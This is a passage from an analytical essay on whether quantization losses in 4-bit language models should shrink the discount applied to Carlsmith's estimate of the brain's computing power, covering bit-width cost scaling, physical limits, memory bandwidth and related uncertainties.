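Here N is the number of operations per second, b is the number of bits in each, and c(b) is the amount of resources one such operation uses on a particular chip. Hidden losses are evidence about b, because if a 4-bit network lacks abilities that its scores seemed to show, b may have to be larger. They don't change the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses or the resources a 4-bit multiplication uses. N changes only if an engineer makes up for the loss with a larger network or longer answers.

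N and b are not entirely independent, because the brain can gain precision by using more cells. Markus Meister, another neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, thinks the brain uses huge numbers of nerve cells to represent one variable, probably because a single cell cannot do so reliably. Averaging m cells with independent errors reduces the error by a factor of √m, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many cells. Going from 4-bit to 8-bit accuracy would therefore take 256 cells instead of one. A digital chip could instead perform a single 8-bit operation, which would greatly reduce N. But if we reduce N for this reason, we have to count 8 bits per operation, so we can't also discount the estimate for 4-bit precision.

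Take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second and suppose, as people who apply a discount do, that they start out as 16-bit operations. The table converts cheaper operations into the number of 16-bit operations that would cost the same:

| Precision of each operation | Cost proportional to bits | Cost proportional to bits squared |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 10 × 10¹⁴ | 10 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
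| 4 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 bits, with 30% of operations at 16 bits | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

If 4 bits are enough to maintain the scores but the full range of abilities needs 8, the discounted figure is too low by a factor of two in the first column and four in the second. Starting from 32-bit operations would make the discount larger but leave these errors the same. If the 10¹⁵ operations are already 8-bit, as Carlsmith's label implies, needing 8 bits would cancel the discount for 4-bit arithmetic and leave his estimate unchanged.

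The correction is smaller if only some operations need the extra bits. If a tenth of them need 8 bits and the rest need only 4, the figure in the first column rises 10%, from 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.75 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's engineers found something like this in Nemotron 3 Ultra, where using 8 bits in a few well-chosen layers reversed the loss on long documents.

The last row of the table shows a larger problem with the simple discount. In OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, 16-bit layers supply about 30% of the weights that each token uses. If the same share of the brain's operations had to stay at 16 bits and the rest ran at 4, resource use proportional to bit width would fall by about half instead of three quarters. That is close to the saving from using 8 bits throughout, even if there were no hidden losses.

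### How cost depends on bits

Both columns have some basis in how computers do arithmetic. Adding two b-bit numbers takes a circuit for each bit, so the work is roughly proportional to b. Multiplying them by the ordinary written method combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows roughly as b². If the numbers have different widths, the work is roughly proportional to the product of the widths. On a chip with circuits designed for the purpose, multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation would take about an eighth of the work of a 16-bit multiplication, and multiplying two 4-bit numbers would take about a sixteenth.

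Carlsmith's simplest model of a synapse needs only an addition. A nerve cell either fires or does not, so the computer adds either the synapse's weight or nothing to the receiving cell's voltage. For that model, it is natural to assume that the computation needed is proportional to the number of bits. A neural network on a GPU multiplies as well as adds, so the computation it needs could fall faster as the number of bits is reduced.

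Published transistor counts fall between the two rules. Carlsmith cites one source for an 8-bit digital multiplier with about 3,000 transistors, and another for three 32-bit designs with about 21,600 to 32,400. The 32-bit designs use 7 to 11 times as many transistors for four times the bits. The increase would be 4 times under the proportional rule and 16 times under the square rule. The comparison is rough because the designs come from papers nine years apart.

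The speed of GPUs fits the proportional rule better. Marchisio and colleagues noted that rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits raises throughput by up to a factor of two over 16 bits, not four. A chip also has to move numbers around and add up the products, and software often keeps those sums in 32 bits, so reducing the work of multiplication doesn't reduce the work of the whole calculation by the same factor. A twofold correction is therefore more realistic than a fourfold one for GPUs.

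Different hardware could change the scaling altogether. In an analog circuit, which represents numbers as electric currents, an 8-bit multiplication takes only 4 to 8 transistors, according to the same source. Addition takes a single wire, because currents that meet add together.

Physical limits provide another way to compare bit widths, and here fewer bits allow more operations. A computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases. On the brain's 20 watts and at body temperature, it could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith divides this by the bits that each operation erases:

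| Bits erased per operation | 4-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Only the b bits of one input | 2 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 8b² bits, for an efficient digital multiplier | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

Moving from 8 bits to 4 roughly doubles the limit in the first row and quadruples it in the second. These limits cap what such a computer could do, but have little influence on current energy use. Each operation on the V100, an Nvidia GPU that Carlsmith uses as an example, takes about a billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

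Memory bandwidth can limit a GPU more than arithmetic does. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a GPU running a brain-like network would have to fetch about one byte of weights for every operation. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is 10¹⁴ bytes per second, about 100 times what a high-end gaming GPU can fetch. With 4-bit weights, the requirement would fall to about 50 times. Hidden losses that forced a return to 8 bits would therefore also double the number of GPUs needed for memory bandwidth, even if the arithmetic took no time. Evidence from weight-only quantization is directly relevant to this requirement.

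### The correction beside the other uncertainties

A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude and a factor of four is 0.6, while Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude. Each input behind that range is more uncertain than the precision. The number of synapses and the average firing rate could each be off by a factor of ten, and the number of operations per signal by a factor of 100.

The choice of what to count could matter even more. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, and not only when a signal arrives, Carlsmith's method would start from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. But the method could also overestimate. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100 chip without knowing how the chip works. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ the chip performs.

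The computation required on a given chip can shift by similar amounts. Another argument against Byrnes is that each nerve cell connects to only a small fraction of the others, while GPUs are fastest at multiplying full tables of numbers. Filling in the missing connections with zeros and updating everything 100 times a second would raise 10¹⁴ useful operations to about 10¹⁷ performed ones. Better software or specialized chips might avoid most of that waste, but a chip's rated speed in FLOP/s is, on its own, weak evidence of how fast it would perform the useful operations.

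### The case that networks tolerate less than they seem to

The argument for a smaller discount starts from Carlsmith's goal of estimating the FLOP/s sufficient for *any* cognitive task that the brain can perform. His examples include writing code to solve a complex problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. An average score on short questions does not test that standard. If 2% of a benchmark's questions depend on an ability that quantization halves, and the original model answers them all correctly, the score falls by one percentage point, which is too little to notice on most tests.

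Quantization first degrades abilities that general intelligence needs and that standard benchmarks test very little. A capable person can follow a long document, keep a calculation on track and remember something heard only once or twice. In the controlled tests, some 4-bit models lost dozens of points on long inputs, small ones made more errors in mathematics, and models lost rarely seen facts several times as often as common ones.

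The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A very small number of people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected. Carlsmith doubts that this makes 80% of the neurons unnecessary, partly because his estimate has to include tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, which may depend on the cerebellum. The cerebellum also accounts for a much smaller share of the brain's energy use, and perhaps of its synapses, than of its neurons. The same caution applies to bits that a network can lose with little effect on its scores.

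### Why the losses may not call for more bits

A failure at 4 bits does not show that a task needs 8 bits, because rounding the same model differently may preserve the ability. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is strictly necessary, and the same is true of precision. One good 4-bit model is evidence that 4 bits are enough for what it can do. To show that 4 bits are not enough for a task, researchers would have to rule out every better way of rounding or training, which no experiment has done.

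Training with the rounding in place, the fairer comparison with a brain, also avoids part of the loss. Repairing the remaining loss can take less compute with more weights than with more bits. In the experiment with invented biographies, the best 4-bit training kept 71% as many facts per weight as 16-bit training, so storing the same number of facts would take about 1.4 times as many weights. If every weight took part in one operation, 10¹⁵ operations would become 1.4 × 10¹⁵, equivalent at 4 bits to 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations at 16 bits. That is more than the simple discount gives but less than the 5 × 10¹⁴ for 8-bit operations. With 3-bit weights, which kept 52%, the result is 3.6 × 10¹⁴, so going below 4 bits would not lower the estimate further.

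This calculation assumes that stored facts grow in proportion to the number of weights, even in large models, and that low-bit activations cause no further loss. However, a mixture-of-experts model can store many more facts without a proportional increase in operations, so compensating for the loss could take fewer operations than calculated here.

Other forms of compensation add little compute or fall outside the estimate. Carefully rounded 4-bit copies of some reasoning models wrote solutions 4% to 14% longer, which would raise 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to at most 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The extra exposures that low-precision models need to learn rare facts add to training compute, which Carlsmith's figure does not include. Needing those exposures could still be a serious obstacle for a system that has to learn continually from single experiences, as a person does.

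The last reply is that the target is human performance, not that of a 16-bit language model. People are poor at reproducing long passages word for word, and Byrnes guesses that even a compressed GPT-3 would hold about 100 times as much information about vocabulary, celebrity gossip and similar subjects as any one person. A model could lose a good deal of that and still know more than most people. Carlsmith also says his estimate need not cover a "superbrain" that matches the best human at every task at once. Damage to a model's Hausa or Malayalam therefore matters less if the model would otherwise speak dozens of languages, which almost no one does.

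This reply does not apply to every loss. Carlsmith cites a study which found that people know about 5,000 faces on average, so human memory for particular things can be extensive even where memory for exact text is weak. People also learn many of these things from few encounters, and low-precision training did worst on material seen only a few times. A machine that could no longer remember what someone had told it once, or use the beginning of a long conversation at the end, would fall short of an ordinary person, however many obscure facts it still knew. The best large 4-bit models use long inputs well. It is unknown whether they learn as much from a single exposure as otherwise identical 16-bit models, because researchers have tested this only in small models with artificial facts.
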